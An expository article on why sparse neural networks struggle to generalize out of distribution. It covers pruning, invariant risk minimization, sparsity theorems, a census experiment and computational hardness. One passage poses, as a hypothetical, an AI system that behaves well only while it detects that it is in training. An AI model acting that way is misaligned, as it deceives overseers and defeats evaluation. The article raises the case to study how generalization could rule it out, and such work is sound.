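# Why it is hard to learn sparse neural networks that generalize out of distribution

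## Sparse networks, spurious features and the subnetwork being sought

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. In a sparse network, most weights are zero. Pruning makes a network sparse by setting weights to zero during or after training. Engineers prune mostly to save memory and computing time, but in the early 2020s some researchers began pruning to get networks that keep working when the data change.

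Neural networks often fail on new data because they rely on a pattern that holds only in the training examples. If part of a network uses a more dependable pattern, deleting everything else should leave a smaller network, or subnetwork, that generalizes better. *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) reported that even networks strongly biased toward the wrong pattern contain such subnetworks. This leaves open how to find one without already having the new data. Even if a good subnetwork exists, it may be impossible to identify from any amount of training data. And even if the training data do contain enough information to identify it, no algorithm may be able to find it in a reasonable time.

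### Distribution shift, environments and features

The Waterbirds dataset illustrates the underlying problem. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced it, placing pictures of birds on backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), the 4,795 training images contain 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background therefore gets 95% of the training images right. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on each background, so the same rule gets half of the images right.

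This is a distribution shift, meaning that the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. In-distribution performance is accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is accuracy on data from another distribution. The background rule has excellent in-distribution performance but is useless OOD.

Detecting such a rule before the test requires training data from more than one source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries, with green pasture behind the cow in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other. The link between cow and grass is strong in both sets, but its strength varies, which suggests that the link is spurious. Shuffling the two sets together, as is common practice, hides this variation.

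Each such source is called an environment. Environments share the true relation between input and label but differ in other respects. A feature is any property of the input that a network can compute, such as an animal's outline or the background color. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and spurious if it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments.

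A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues makes the distinction between invariant and spurious features precise. Let x₁ be a random number with variance σ², let y be x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let x₂ be y plus noise of variance 1. One training environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. Regressing y on x₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in both, so x₁ is invariant. Regressing y on x₂ gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second, so x₂, an effect of y rather than a cause, is spurious. Yet x₂ predicts y much better in training, with a mean squared error just under 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for x₁. A new environment could set x₂ to a million regardless of y, and a predictor built on x₂ would then make enormous errors.

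### Masks, magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

A neural network computes f(x; w) from an input x and a list of weights w. A mask m is a list of zeros and ones of the same length as w, and m∘w multiplies the two entry by entry. The subnetwork f(x; m∘w) keeps the weights where m is 1 and sets the rest to zero. Searching for a subnetwork means searching for m, and sometimes also for new values of the remaining weights.

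The simplest way to choose m is magnitude pruning, which means training the network and then setting the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Frankle and Carbin (2018) built on this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, with a procedure that many later papers reuse.

1. Give the network random initial weights w₀.
2. Train it.
3. Prune the smallest of the trained weights, which fixes the mask m.
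4. Rewind the surviving weights to their values in w₀, and train the subnetwork f(x; m∘w₀) by itself.

The procedure can run once or in rounds. Removing 20% of the surviving weights per round leaves about 21% of the network after seven rounds. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork (a "winning ticket") that can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin pruned a small network of 266,000 weights trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 13.5% of the weights left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points above the original's, and it fell back to the original level only at 3.6%. The initial weights mattered a good deal. When they kept the mask but drew new random starting values, accuracy dropped below the original's with about 21% of the weights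 left. With the old starting values, this didn't happen until 2.9% were left.

Larger networks need a change to step 4. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found that rewinding the weights to their initial values left subnetworks of ResNet-50, an image classifier, 2.4 points below the full network, while rewinding to values from early in training produced subnetworks that matched it. The search also takes a lot of compute because each round requires training again. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability among the open issues.

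All of these experiments judge a ticket by its in-distribution performance. The subnetwork sought here is instead the one with the best OOD performance after training from scratch for as many steps as the full network, as defined in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022). Magnitude pruning does not select for this. It keeps the largest weights, and a weight can be large because it carries a spurious feature that was very useful in training.

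### Weight sparsity and feature sparsity

A network has weight sparsity if most of its weights are zero, and feature sparsity if its output depends on few features of the input. The argument that sparsity helps OOD performance is mostly about feature sparsity, which pruning does not directly control.

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) use the second sense. They call a hypothesis k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n input features, and prove that such hypotheses generalize to new data under certain conditions on the relevant features. Their motivating example is a classifier of cats and dogs whose training images all happen to have a red top-left pixel. A network that labels the animals correctly when that pixel is red but swaps them when it is yellow would also fit the training data. A preference for fewer features excludes this network,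 because it depends on the pixel in addition to the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

Weight sparsity gives no such protection. Take images of digits in red or green ink, stored as a red channel and a green channel. A handful of nonzero weights, from a few central pixels of each channel to the output, would be enough to tell red digits from green ones, and the resulting network would be extremely sparse and would rely wholly on color. Now take a network with no zero weights at all, whose first layer gives each pixel the same weight in the red channel as in the green. The color cancels, and the output can depend only on the digit's shape. (Shape is one feature in the sense used here, although reading it takes many pixels.)

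The mismatch is greater in trained networks. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the first layer often applies an arbitrary linear transformation to the input, which can spread dependence on one coordinate over many. To cover this case, they also study functions that depend on a few directions in the input space, which need not align with the coordinates. There is no simple way to delete a direction by masking individual weights, and a feature spread over thousands of weights may survive the loss of most of them.

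### Three training objectives

If pruning alone does not select features, the training objective has to do it. For a network f, let Rₑ(f) be its risk in environment e, meaning its average loss there, and let there be K training environments of equal size. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train, pools the data and minimizes

(1/K) Σₑ Rₑ(f).

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation of the input on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Taken literally, that puts one optimization problem inside another. The practical form, IRMv1, replaces the inner problem with a penalty. It multiplies the network's output by a number s and measures how quickly the risk changes with s at s = 1:

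(1/K) Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (d/ds Rₑ(s·f) at s = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero in an environment when no small rescaling of the output would lower the risk there. For a classifier, the scale of the output sets its confidence. If a feature is right 75% of the time in every environment, a classifier that relies on it should be 75% confident in all of them, and the penalty can be zero. If a feature is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, the right confidence differs between them, so no single output scale suits both.

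Risk extrapolation (REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), compares the risks directly. Its simpler version minimizes

(1/K) Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · Varₑ Rₑ(f),

where the last term is the variance of the risks across environments. (The original formula adds up the risks instead of averaging them, which changes the scale of λ.) With λ = 0 both methods reduce to ERM. A large λ in REx can raise the risk in the easier environment for the sake of equality, and this is intended: the extra accuracy there may come from the spurious feature.

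### Colored MNIST with a budget of one feature

Colored MNIST, also from Arjovsky and colleagues, is the standard test for these objectives. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, and the experimenters then flip each label with probability 0.25. Even a classifier that identifies every digit correctly from its shape will therefore disagree with a quarter of the labels in every environment. The experimenters then color each digit to match its final label, but flip the color with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment, where the association between color and label is reversed.

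Suppose now that a sparsity budget allows the network exactly one feature. The candidates are color and shape.

| Feature kept | Error in the two training environments | Mean | Variance | Error at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

ERM keeps color because its average error is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for shape. Minimizing the error in the worse of the two training environments also keeps color, since its error there is 0.20. With the REx penalty, using error as the risk, the objective is 0.15 + 0.0025λ for color and 0.25 for shape, so shape has the lower value only when λ exceeds 40 (or 80, if the risks are added instead of averaged). The budget is the same in every case and limits only how many features the network keeps, so something else must determine which ones.

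Full-size networks without a budget behave much as the arithmetic suggests. Arjovsky and colleagues found that ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only grayscale images scored 73.0% at test, close to the ceiling of 75%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports a test accuracy of 68.7% for REx with the same settings.

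These successes depend on careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the IRM experiment's λ of about 91,000 came from a random search over 50 trials. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original implementation works only if λ jumps at the right time, roughly 200 to 300 steps into training, though a common normalization technique made it less fragile. On DomainBed, a benchmark suite, IRM and REx lose their advantage over ERM when models are selected using only data from the training environments. Scores on Colored MNIST were then 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for REx. This matters because someone facing a real shift has no test environment to tune on.

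The penalties also work only if the training environments differ enough. If the color errors in the example change from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.14 and 0.16, their mean is still 0.15, but their variance falls to 0.0001, and shape has the lower penalized loss only when λ exceeds 1,000. If the two errors are equal, no λ is large enough. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, under IRMv1, a spurious feature with a low loss can come close to satisfying the constraint when the training environments are very similar. For this reason, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, deliberately varies the strength of the spurious correlation between its training sets.

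Which penalty works also depends on the problem. In the regression example with x₁ and x₂, the invariant predictor has risks of 10 and 20, with a variance of 25, while the spurious predictor's risks are nearly equal. REx would select the spurious variable at any λ. The IRMv1 penalty is zero for x₁, so IRMv1 selects x₁ if λ is large enough. In the REx experiments, REx also performed poorly when the label noise differed between environments.

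In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) limit how many parameters the network can use throughout training, and use the IRM penalty to guide which parameters to keep. They argue that both are needed, because IRM easily overfits and lets in spurious features when a network is overparameterized (has more parameters than training examples), while pruning only after training can discard the invariant features.

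Later experiments often use a version of Colored MNIST with one class for each of the ten digits, which Zhang and colleagues introduced as FullColoredMNIST. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, each digit has its own background color, which appears in 80% of that digit's images in one training environment and 60% in the other. The remaining training images and all test images have random background colors. Some studies use a single training set instead of several environments, so IRM and REx have no environments to compare. In the most extreme setting of *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022), 54,751 training images have the expected color and 249 do not.

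In the ten-class version, unlike the original, the digit determines the label completely, without random flips, so shape has zero error in training and color does not. If ERM could keep only one feature, it would keep shape, the invariant one. Yet the network that Wang and colleagues trained with ERM scored only 62.2% at test, against 94.0% for one trained on randomly colored images. Ordinary training still produced a network that relies on color, even though shape gives a lower training error.

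## Statistical theory: when a sparse solution would generalize

Statistical learning theory covers how many examples it takes to trust a sparse rule that fits the training data, and under which changes in the data the rule remains accurate. It takes the rule as given and does not cover how training might find a better one, such as one that uses only shape.

### Sparse rules and a single training distribution

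Aaronson and colleagues, whose paper appeared in March 2026 and in revised form that November, start from a 1989 theorem about data that do not change. The theorem relies on the VC dimension (short for Vapnik–Chervonenkis), which measures how flexible a class of yes-or-no rules is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible labeling of those points, some rule in the class produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For linear classifiers on n features it is n + 1. Suppose that the true rule f belongs to a class of VC dimension d, and that the learner sees

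m ≥ C · (d/ε) · log(1/(δε))

random examples, where C is a fixed constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε on fresh data from the same distribution.

To let the distribution change, Aaronson and colleagues restrict the class to k-sparse hypotheses, which depend on at most k of the n features. Let Feat(h) be the set of features that a hypothesis h uses, and let A be the union of Feat(h) and Feat(f), which has at most 2k members. Let d now be the VC dimension of the rules allowed on k fixed features. If f is itself k-sparse and

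m ≥ C · ((d + k log n)/ε) · log(1/(δε)),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse h that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε on every test distribution in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change in any way, including to values that never occurred in training.

The proof takes four steps.

1. By the 1989 theorem, h and f disagree with probability at most ε on the training distribution.
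2. Whether they disagree on a given input depends only on that input's features in A, because neither rule uses any others.
3. The probability of disagreement therefore depends only on the joint distribution of the features in A.
4. That distribution is the same at test, so the error is the same too.

The condition has to cover the features of the learned rule as well as those of the true one. Suppose the true rule is f = x₁ and the learned rule is h = x₁ XOR x₂, where both features are 0 or 1. Then h equals f when x₂ is 0 and is the opposite of f when x₂ is 1. If x₂ is 0 in every training example and 1 in every test example, h fits all the training data but gets every test example wrong, even if x₁, the only feature f depends on, has the same distribution in both. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to h here, because A contains x₂ and the distribution of x₂ has changed.

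This is another version of the red pixel in the cats and dogs example. Aaronson and colleagues also have in mind a case from AI safety, where x₂ indicates whether an AI system is in training or in deployment and h is the rule of behaving well only during training. A limit of one feature excludes h, but if two are allowed, generalization depends on which of the fitting rules the learner picks. The learner does not need to know Feat(f), since the theorem holds for all fitting k-sparse hypotheses at once, but the family of test distributions covered by the guarantee depends on the hypothesis.

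For the same reason, sparsity cannot settle every choice between features. Suppose every waterbird in Waterbirds stood on water and every landbird on land. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background would each use one feature and fit every training image. The theorem would also apply to the background rule, but only for test sets in which birds and backgrounds are still paired this way. A preference for fewer features can exclude a rule that adds an unneeded feature to the right one, but not a rule that replaces the right feature with an equally predictive wrong one.

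### Partial overlap and noisy labels

Training and test data rarely agree exactly on any set of features, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for partial agreement. It requires that every event that involves only the features in A and has a test probability of at least ε has a training probability at least r times its test probability, where r is at most 1. The theorem then holds with rε in place of ε in the sample bound. If some combination of relevant features makes up 1% of the training data and 25% of the test data, r is at most 0.04, and the number of examples needed rises at least 25-fold. If the combination never occurs in training, r is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

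This is still a weaker requirement than in older theory. The standard bounds for domain adaptation (learning on one distribution for use on another) include a term for how well the hypothesis class can distinguish the two distributions. A single pixel that is red in training and yellow at test can maximize that term and make the bound useless. In the sparse version, the pixel matters only if h or f uses it.

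A further theorem drops the assumption that some rule is perfect. Let a be the lowest training error of any k-sparse rule, and b the lowest sum of training and test error that any single k-sparse rule achieves. With a number of examples of order (d + k log n + log(1/δ))/(r²ε²), a k-sparse rule that minimizes training error has a test error of at most

(a + b)/r + ε.

The bound gives no guarantee on the original two-class Colored MNIST, where color, the spurious feature, predicts the training labels better than shape, the invariant one. With a budget of one feature and the two training environments pooled, a is 0.15, the error of color. Shape gives the lowest sum of errors, so b is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Color and shape predict different labels for 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images, so r is 0.325/0.70, or about 0.46. The bound is therefore 0.65/0.46, or about 1.4, which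 excludes nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A low bound would be false here, since ERM with this budget keeps color.

### The price of not knowing which features matter

The term k log n in the sample bound is the price of searching for the right features. It comes from a lemma about unions. If M classes each have VC dimension at most d, their union has VC dimension at most 4d + 10 ln M. To shatter D points, the union must produce all 2^D labelings, so at least one of the M classes must produce 2^D/M of them by itself, and a standard result limits how many labelings a class of VC dimension d can produce. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose k features out of n, so the k-sparse class has VC dimension at most

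4d + 10 k ln n.

For linear classifiers on five fixed features, d is 6, so if the five features can be any of 10,000, the bound is 24 + 50 · ln(10,000), or about 485. Linear classifiers on all 10,000 features have VC dimension 10,001, about twenty times as much, and the number of examples in the theorem grows in proportion. Doubling the number of candidate features to 20,000 would add about 35 to the bound for the sparse classifiers and 10,000 to the VC dimension of the classifiers that use every feature.

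The true figure is lower than 485 suggests. *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression* (Abramovich and Grinshtein, 2017) proves that for linear classifiers without a constant term, the VC dimension of the k-sparse class lies between k log₂(2n/k) and 2k log₂(en/k). For 5 features out of 10,000, that is between 60 and 124. If the five features were known, the VC dimension would be 5, so not knowing them makes it at least twelve times as large, though still far below the 10,000 for linear classifiers that use every feature. The paper also shows that, for some arrangements of the input data, no method can achieve an excess error below order √(k ln(en/k)/m) with m examples, so a better proof could not remove the logarithm in general.

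Considering more feature sets requires little additional data, because the amount needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sets. But the time needed to try every set grows in proportion to the number of sets.

### Directions instead of coordinates

All of this depends on which properties of the input count as features. Aaronson and colleagues trace the difficulty to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. A thing is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterward. Every emerald seen so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green." In the paper's version, the green rule depends only on whether the stone is an emerald, while the grue rule also depends on the time, so sparsity favors green. Goodman replied to this kind of argument that people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words would find "green"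 the complicated concept. Neural networks raise a similar problem because, when the first layer mixes all the inputs, no particular set of coordinates is the natural one.

The proposed remedy is to count directions instead of coordinates. A subspace junta is a function f(x) = g(Wx), where the matrix W has n columns and k rows, one for each direction. The theorem on changing distributions also holds for subspace juntas, with almost the same proof. A is now the space spanned by the rows of the learned W and the true W, which has at most 2k dimensions. It is enough for the training and test data to have the same distribution when projected onto A.

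The data requirement does not extend as easily. There are infinitely many directions, so the lemma about unions no longer applies, and the VC dimension can be infinite even when g is a single fixed function. In the paper's example, g is a square wave, equal to 1 when the integer part of its input is odd and 0 otherwise. For points at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along one axis, the desired labels form the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. A direction w whose cosine with the axis equals that number gives every point its desired label, because multiplying by 2ⁱ moves the i-th digit into the units place, where it determines whether the integer part is odd. This works for any number of points.

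Ruling out such functions restores a finite bound. If g combines t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ, a form that covers classifiers built from networks with the common ReLU activation, the VC dimension is at most

2 (kn + t · C(k+ℓ, ℓ)) · log₂(12t(ℓ+1)),

where C(k+ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from k + ℓ. This grows in proportion to n instead of log n, and no proof can improve on that in general. With one direction and one threshold, the class already contains every linear classifier without a constant term, and its VC dimension is n. For 10,000 inputs, a single unknown direction costs 10,000, while five unknown coordinates cost at most 124. A rule that depends on few directions is still robust to changes in all the others, but most of the saving in data is gone.

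Sparsity also protects less against the XOR rule when the model can choose any direction. For features that are 0 or 1, x₁ XOR x₂ equals 1 exactly when x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the rule depends on a single direction, just as x₁ does. If g can pick out an interval, the two rules are equally sparse. Excluding the XOR rule then requires restricting g, for example to a single threshold.

### A census experiment with a convex problem

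Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the theory with data from the 2024 American Community Survey. Their model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained it on Californians and tested it on Texans, keeping only people in the 30 occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 people from California and 58,797 from Texas. They turned every category into a separate column of zeros and ones, which gave 711 columns. Only 287 of these come from the features that the benchmark's designers chose for predicting income.

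The model is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients to the loss and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. With a stronger penalty, the model uses fewer columns. The experimenters tried 17 penalty strengths, each on five random splits of the California data into 80% training and 20% validation data. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

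| Columns in use (average) | Validation, California | Test, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8245 | 0.8172 |
| 52 | 0.8674 | 0.8608 |
| 102 | 0.8754 | 0.8681 |
| 164 | 0.8762 | 0.8679 |
| 449 | 0.8773 | 0.8624 |
| 604 | 0.8772 | 0.8542 |
| 672 | 0.8767 | 0.8289 |
| 702 | 0.8763 | 0.7729 |

OOD accuracy in Texas peaks at 0.868 with about 102 columns and falls to 0.773 with about 702. Validation accuracy in California peaks near 449 columns, where OOD accuracy is 0.862, so choosing the model by validation score would have lost only 0.006. The larger danger is that the validation scores are almost flat. From 102 columns upward they all lie between 0.8754 and 0.8773, a range about as wide as the standard deviation between random splits, and the model with 702 columns scores slightly higher than the one with 102. The loss of nearly ten points in Texas is therefore hardly detectable from California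 data alone. Preferring sparser models could have broken the near-tie, since the sparsest model within 0.002 of the best validation score is the one with 102 columns, but it is easy to choose that tolerance after seeing the Texas results.

The experiment is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it directly. For each model, the experimenters measured how much the distribution of each column the model used differs between the two states. The largest difference rises at around 100 columns, where OOD accuracy starts to fall. But as Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem concerns the joint distribution of the relevant features, including those of the true function, which are unknown. Part of the shift also comes from how categories are coded as columns. A column for a category that appears only in California is always zero in Texas, so any weight on it has no effect at test time.

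For each penalty strength, this training problem is convex, so it has no poor local solutions in which a solver could get stuck. The problem that arises between 102 and 702 columns therefore comes from having to choose among 17 models, not from a failure to minimize the training objective. The training distribution does not determine which one to choose. Training a neural network requires the same choice, with the added difficulty that the training problem is non-convex.

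### Invariance penalties with more features than examples

Differences between environments can help with that choice, but in a large model the training loss may no longer reflect them. Zhou and colleagues show how in a linear model with two environments and three kinds of features:

- Invariant features determine the label, through y = γ·x_inv + noise, with the same coefficients γ in both environments.
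- Spurious features are copies of the label with noise added, and the strength of that noise depends on the environment.
- Random features are pure noise.

Let d_inv, d_s and d_r be their numbers, which add up to d, and let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of training examples in the two environments. The learner picks a mask over the features and fits a linear predictor to the remaining features, using squared error and the IRM penalty. Ideally, the mask that keeps only the invariant features would have a lower training loss than every other mask.

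Zhou and colleagues prove that this hope fails once d exceeds n₁ + n₂. A linear predictor with more coefficients than examples can, outside of degenerate cases, match every training label exactly. Its risk is then zero in both environments, and so is the IRM penalty, because no change to the predictor can lower its risk further. The mask that keeps every feature therefore has a loss of zero, and the invariant mask cannot do better. A corollary shows that if d_s + d_r alone exceeds n₁ + n₂, even a predictor that uses only spurious and random features can reach zero loss. For example, with 500 examples per environment, 10 invariant features and 1,100 others, a predictor that ignores all the invariant features can have the same zero training loss as one that uses them.

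Because the penalty is zero, increasing its weight does not help, and neither do environments that differ more. REx fails in the same way, since the variance of two zero risks is zero. Overparameterization is therefore a different problem from the similar environments in the Colored MNIST arithmetic, where the penalty was positive but too small to outweigh the advantage of color.

A budget on the number of features restores the penalty. In the main theorem of Zhou and colleagues, the learner may keep at most K = d_inv features, and each environment supplies n examples with

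n > Q₁ + Q₂ ln(d/δ),

where Q₁ and Q₂ do not depend on the total number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the invariant mask then has a strictly lower loss than every other mask within the budget. With so few features, no predictor can memorize the labels, and every wrong mask pays in one of two ways. If it contains a spurious feature, the best coefficients differ between the environments and the penalty is positive. If it contains only invariant and random features, it has left out at least one invariant feature, and the risk goes up by the share of the label's variation that the missing feature explains.

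The budget would not be enough without the penalty. In the earlier regression example, ERM with a budget of one feature would keep the spurious x₂.

The theorem requires several assumptions besides linearity. The noise must not have heavy tails. Every invariant feature must explain at least some minimum amount of the label's variation, and the noise strength of every spurious feature must differ between the environments by at least some minimum amount. The learner must set the budget to exactly d_inv, which nobody knows in practice, although Zhou and colleagues report that their algorithm was not sensitive to it. The proof also sets the penalty weight from unknown properties of the data, and the weight grows as the environments become more alike. The penalty in the proof is the gap between the predictor's risk in an environment and the lowest risk possible there with the same features. IRMv1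 approximates this gap. Zhou and colleagues present the analysis as a source of intuition rather than a thorough treatment.

### The dispute over the proof

Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, argue that the proof is wrong and that theirs is the first correct analysis of sparse IRM for a finite number of examples. Both proofs split the penalty for a given mask into three parts: the sampling error of the predictor fitted to all environments together, the sampling error of the predictors fitted to each environment separately, and the real gap between the environments. The gap is zero for the invariant mask and positive for any mask with a spurious feature. With enough examples, the two sampling errors become too small to hide the gap.

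The objection concerns the sampling error of the separate predictors. Zhou and colleagues equate a difference in empirical risk with a distance between the estimated coefficients and the ideal ones, and then bound that distance. According to Du and Banerjee, the equality does not hold in general for an arbitrary set of features and a finite sample, and the bound lacks a term for misspecification. The equality is a standard least-squares identity if the distance is squared, so the missing term is the more serious part of the objection. A linear model is misspecified when its features do not include everything that drives the label. If a mask leaves out some invariant features, the predictor's residual contains the contribution of those features as well as the label noise, but the bound in the original proof accounts only for the noise. The proof is therefore incomplete, because the theorem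 has to compare the invariant mask with all the wrong ones and the error estimate is valid only for correctly specified models.

The repaired theorem looks much like the original. For any number of environments E, if each supplies a number of examples of order

poly(d_inv) · log(E·d/δ),

where poly(d_inv) is some polynomial in the number of invariant features, then the invariant set has a lower training loss than every other set of at most d_inv features, with probability at least 1 − δ. There is one important change to the model. In the original, every spurious feature carries a full-strength copy of the label, so the overall size of the input grows with the number of spurious features. Du and Banerjee note that under this scaling the sample bound depends on the numbers of spurious and random features too. They add scale factors that allow individual spurious and random features to be weak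 when there are many of them, and obtain the logarithm in that setting. The attractive claim that useless features cost almost nothing thus holds when their combined strength stays limited. For the original model, their analysis does not support it.

They also prove that, in this model, ERM fails to recover the invariant features even with unlimited data, with or without a sparsity constraint.

### How much the environments must differ

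The claim to the first correct analysis covers only the original form of sparse IRM. Two years earlier, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, had proved finite-sample guarantees for a different estimator. For a linear predictor with coefficients β, it minimizes

Σₑ Rₑ(β) + γ Σⱼ Σₑ (Eₑ[(y − β·x) xⱼ])²,

where γ is now the weight of the penalty, Eₑ is the average in environment e, and the sum over j includes only features with nonzero coefficients. The penalty is zero when the prediction errors are uncorrelated with every feature in use, in every environment. If a feature in use did correlate with the errors somewhere, a different coefficient would suit that environment better.

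This estimator requires the environments to differ enough. Some features may be correlated with the noise in the true equation for y in a way that does not cancel out when summed over environments. For every set of features that includes at least one of these, the best linear predictor using only that set must differ between at least two environments. Fan and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the true coefficients are the unique minimizer once γ is large enough, and that no weaker condition would suffice for a method that uses only linear relations in the data.

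The regression example with x₁ and x₂ meets the condition. The best coefficient for x₂ alone differs between the environments, and so do the best coefficients for both features together, which are 0.091 and 0.909 in the first environment and 0.048 and 0.952 in the second. Because the differences are small, the invariant predictor minimizes the objective only when the penalty weight γ exceeds about 160. REx fails on this example at any weight, so the form of the penalty matters as well as the data.

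Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how the number of examples depends on the difference between environments. Their model is also linear, with Gaussian data, but the invariant features form a k-dimensional subspace in an arbitrary basis, as in a subspace junta. With n examples in each of E environments, no method can bring the expected squared error in estimating that subspace below the order of

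k(d − k)/(nE),

and this rate is achievable if the environments are diverse enough. The error grows almost in proportion to d when k is small, which agrees with the result for subspace juntas: the logarithm is available only to a learner who knows the right coordinates. When the environments differ through shifts in the averages of the spurious features, the number of examples at which recovery becomes possible is proportional to one over the square of the size of the shifts. Environments half as different require four times as much data. If the shifts are zero, the subspace can be impossible to identify from any amount of data.

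Zhou, Li and colleagues require the shifts between environments to cover every spurious direction, because a direction in which the environments agree looks invariant. Even large shifts are therefore not enough if they all point the same way. Data from ten hospitals with ten different scanners would expose a model's reliance on the scanner, but not on a labeling habit that all ten hospitals share.

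### From a guarantee to a method

Even if all their assumptions hold, these theorems do not directly apply to pruning networks, because they concern masks on features. The algorithm that Zhou and colleagues use in their experiments masks a network's weights instead, and Du and Banerjee point out that the representation it produces need not be sparse and that the last layer stays fully connected. Their own method applies the sparsity constraint to the last layer, treating the previous layer's outputs as the features. This matches the theory better, but it can succeed only if those outputs already keep invariant and spurious information apart, since a last-layer mask cannot separate shape from color if every output mixes the two.

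The theorems also give little help in finding the solution. The guarantee that Aaronson and colleagues give applies to any sparse hypothesis that fits the data, however the learner found it, and they leave explicit algorithms for recovering the relevant subspace as an open problem. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues and its repaired version rely on comparing the losses of every mask within the budget. Du and Banerjee do analyze a fast alternative, iterative hard thresholding, which takes a gradient step, keeps the s largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and repeats. Under further assumptions, they bound the distance between its result and the ideal coefficients by a term of order √(d_inv log d / n) plus a constant. This is weaker than exact recovery of the invariant features, and the assumptions may not hold in hard instances. Without them, the fallback is exhaustive search, which for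 5 features out of 10,000 means checking about 8 × 10¹⁷ subsets.

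## Complexity theory: how hard it is to find the invariant features

Exhaustive search is slow, but a faster algorithm might find the invariant features without checking every subset, just as computers sort a million names without trying every order. Complexity theory studies when such shortcuts are possible. Its main result for invariant features is negative in the worst case, even for a learner with unlimited data.

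### What NP-hard means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer. The class NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution. A standard example is 3SAT, which asks whether a formula such as

(v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (not v₁ or v₃ or v₄)

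has an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes every bracket true. Each bracket is a clause. Checking one assignment is quick, but N variables have 2^N assignments.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, a fast procedure that turns any 3SAT formula into an instance of the problem with the same answer. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, though those instances may be rare.

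### The best k features for a linear model

Even without any change in distribution, it is hard in this sense to find the k features out of d that give a linear model the lowest squared error. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace this result to Huo and Ni (2007), who showed that minimizing squared error plus a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients is NP-hard.

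This hardness is rarely an obstacle in practice, because replacing the count of nonzero coefficients with the L1 penalty of the census experiment makes the problem convex. With m examples, the squared prediction error of the L1 solution falls in proportion to 1/√m in general, and in proportion to 1/m under the restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly requires that no small group of features be nearly redundant. Under that condition, a hundred times more data cuts the error by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Without it, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat the 1/√m rate in general if P ≠ NP. Using a fast algorithm therefore means accepting a slower rate, but the error still goes to zero.

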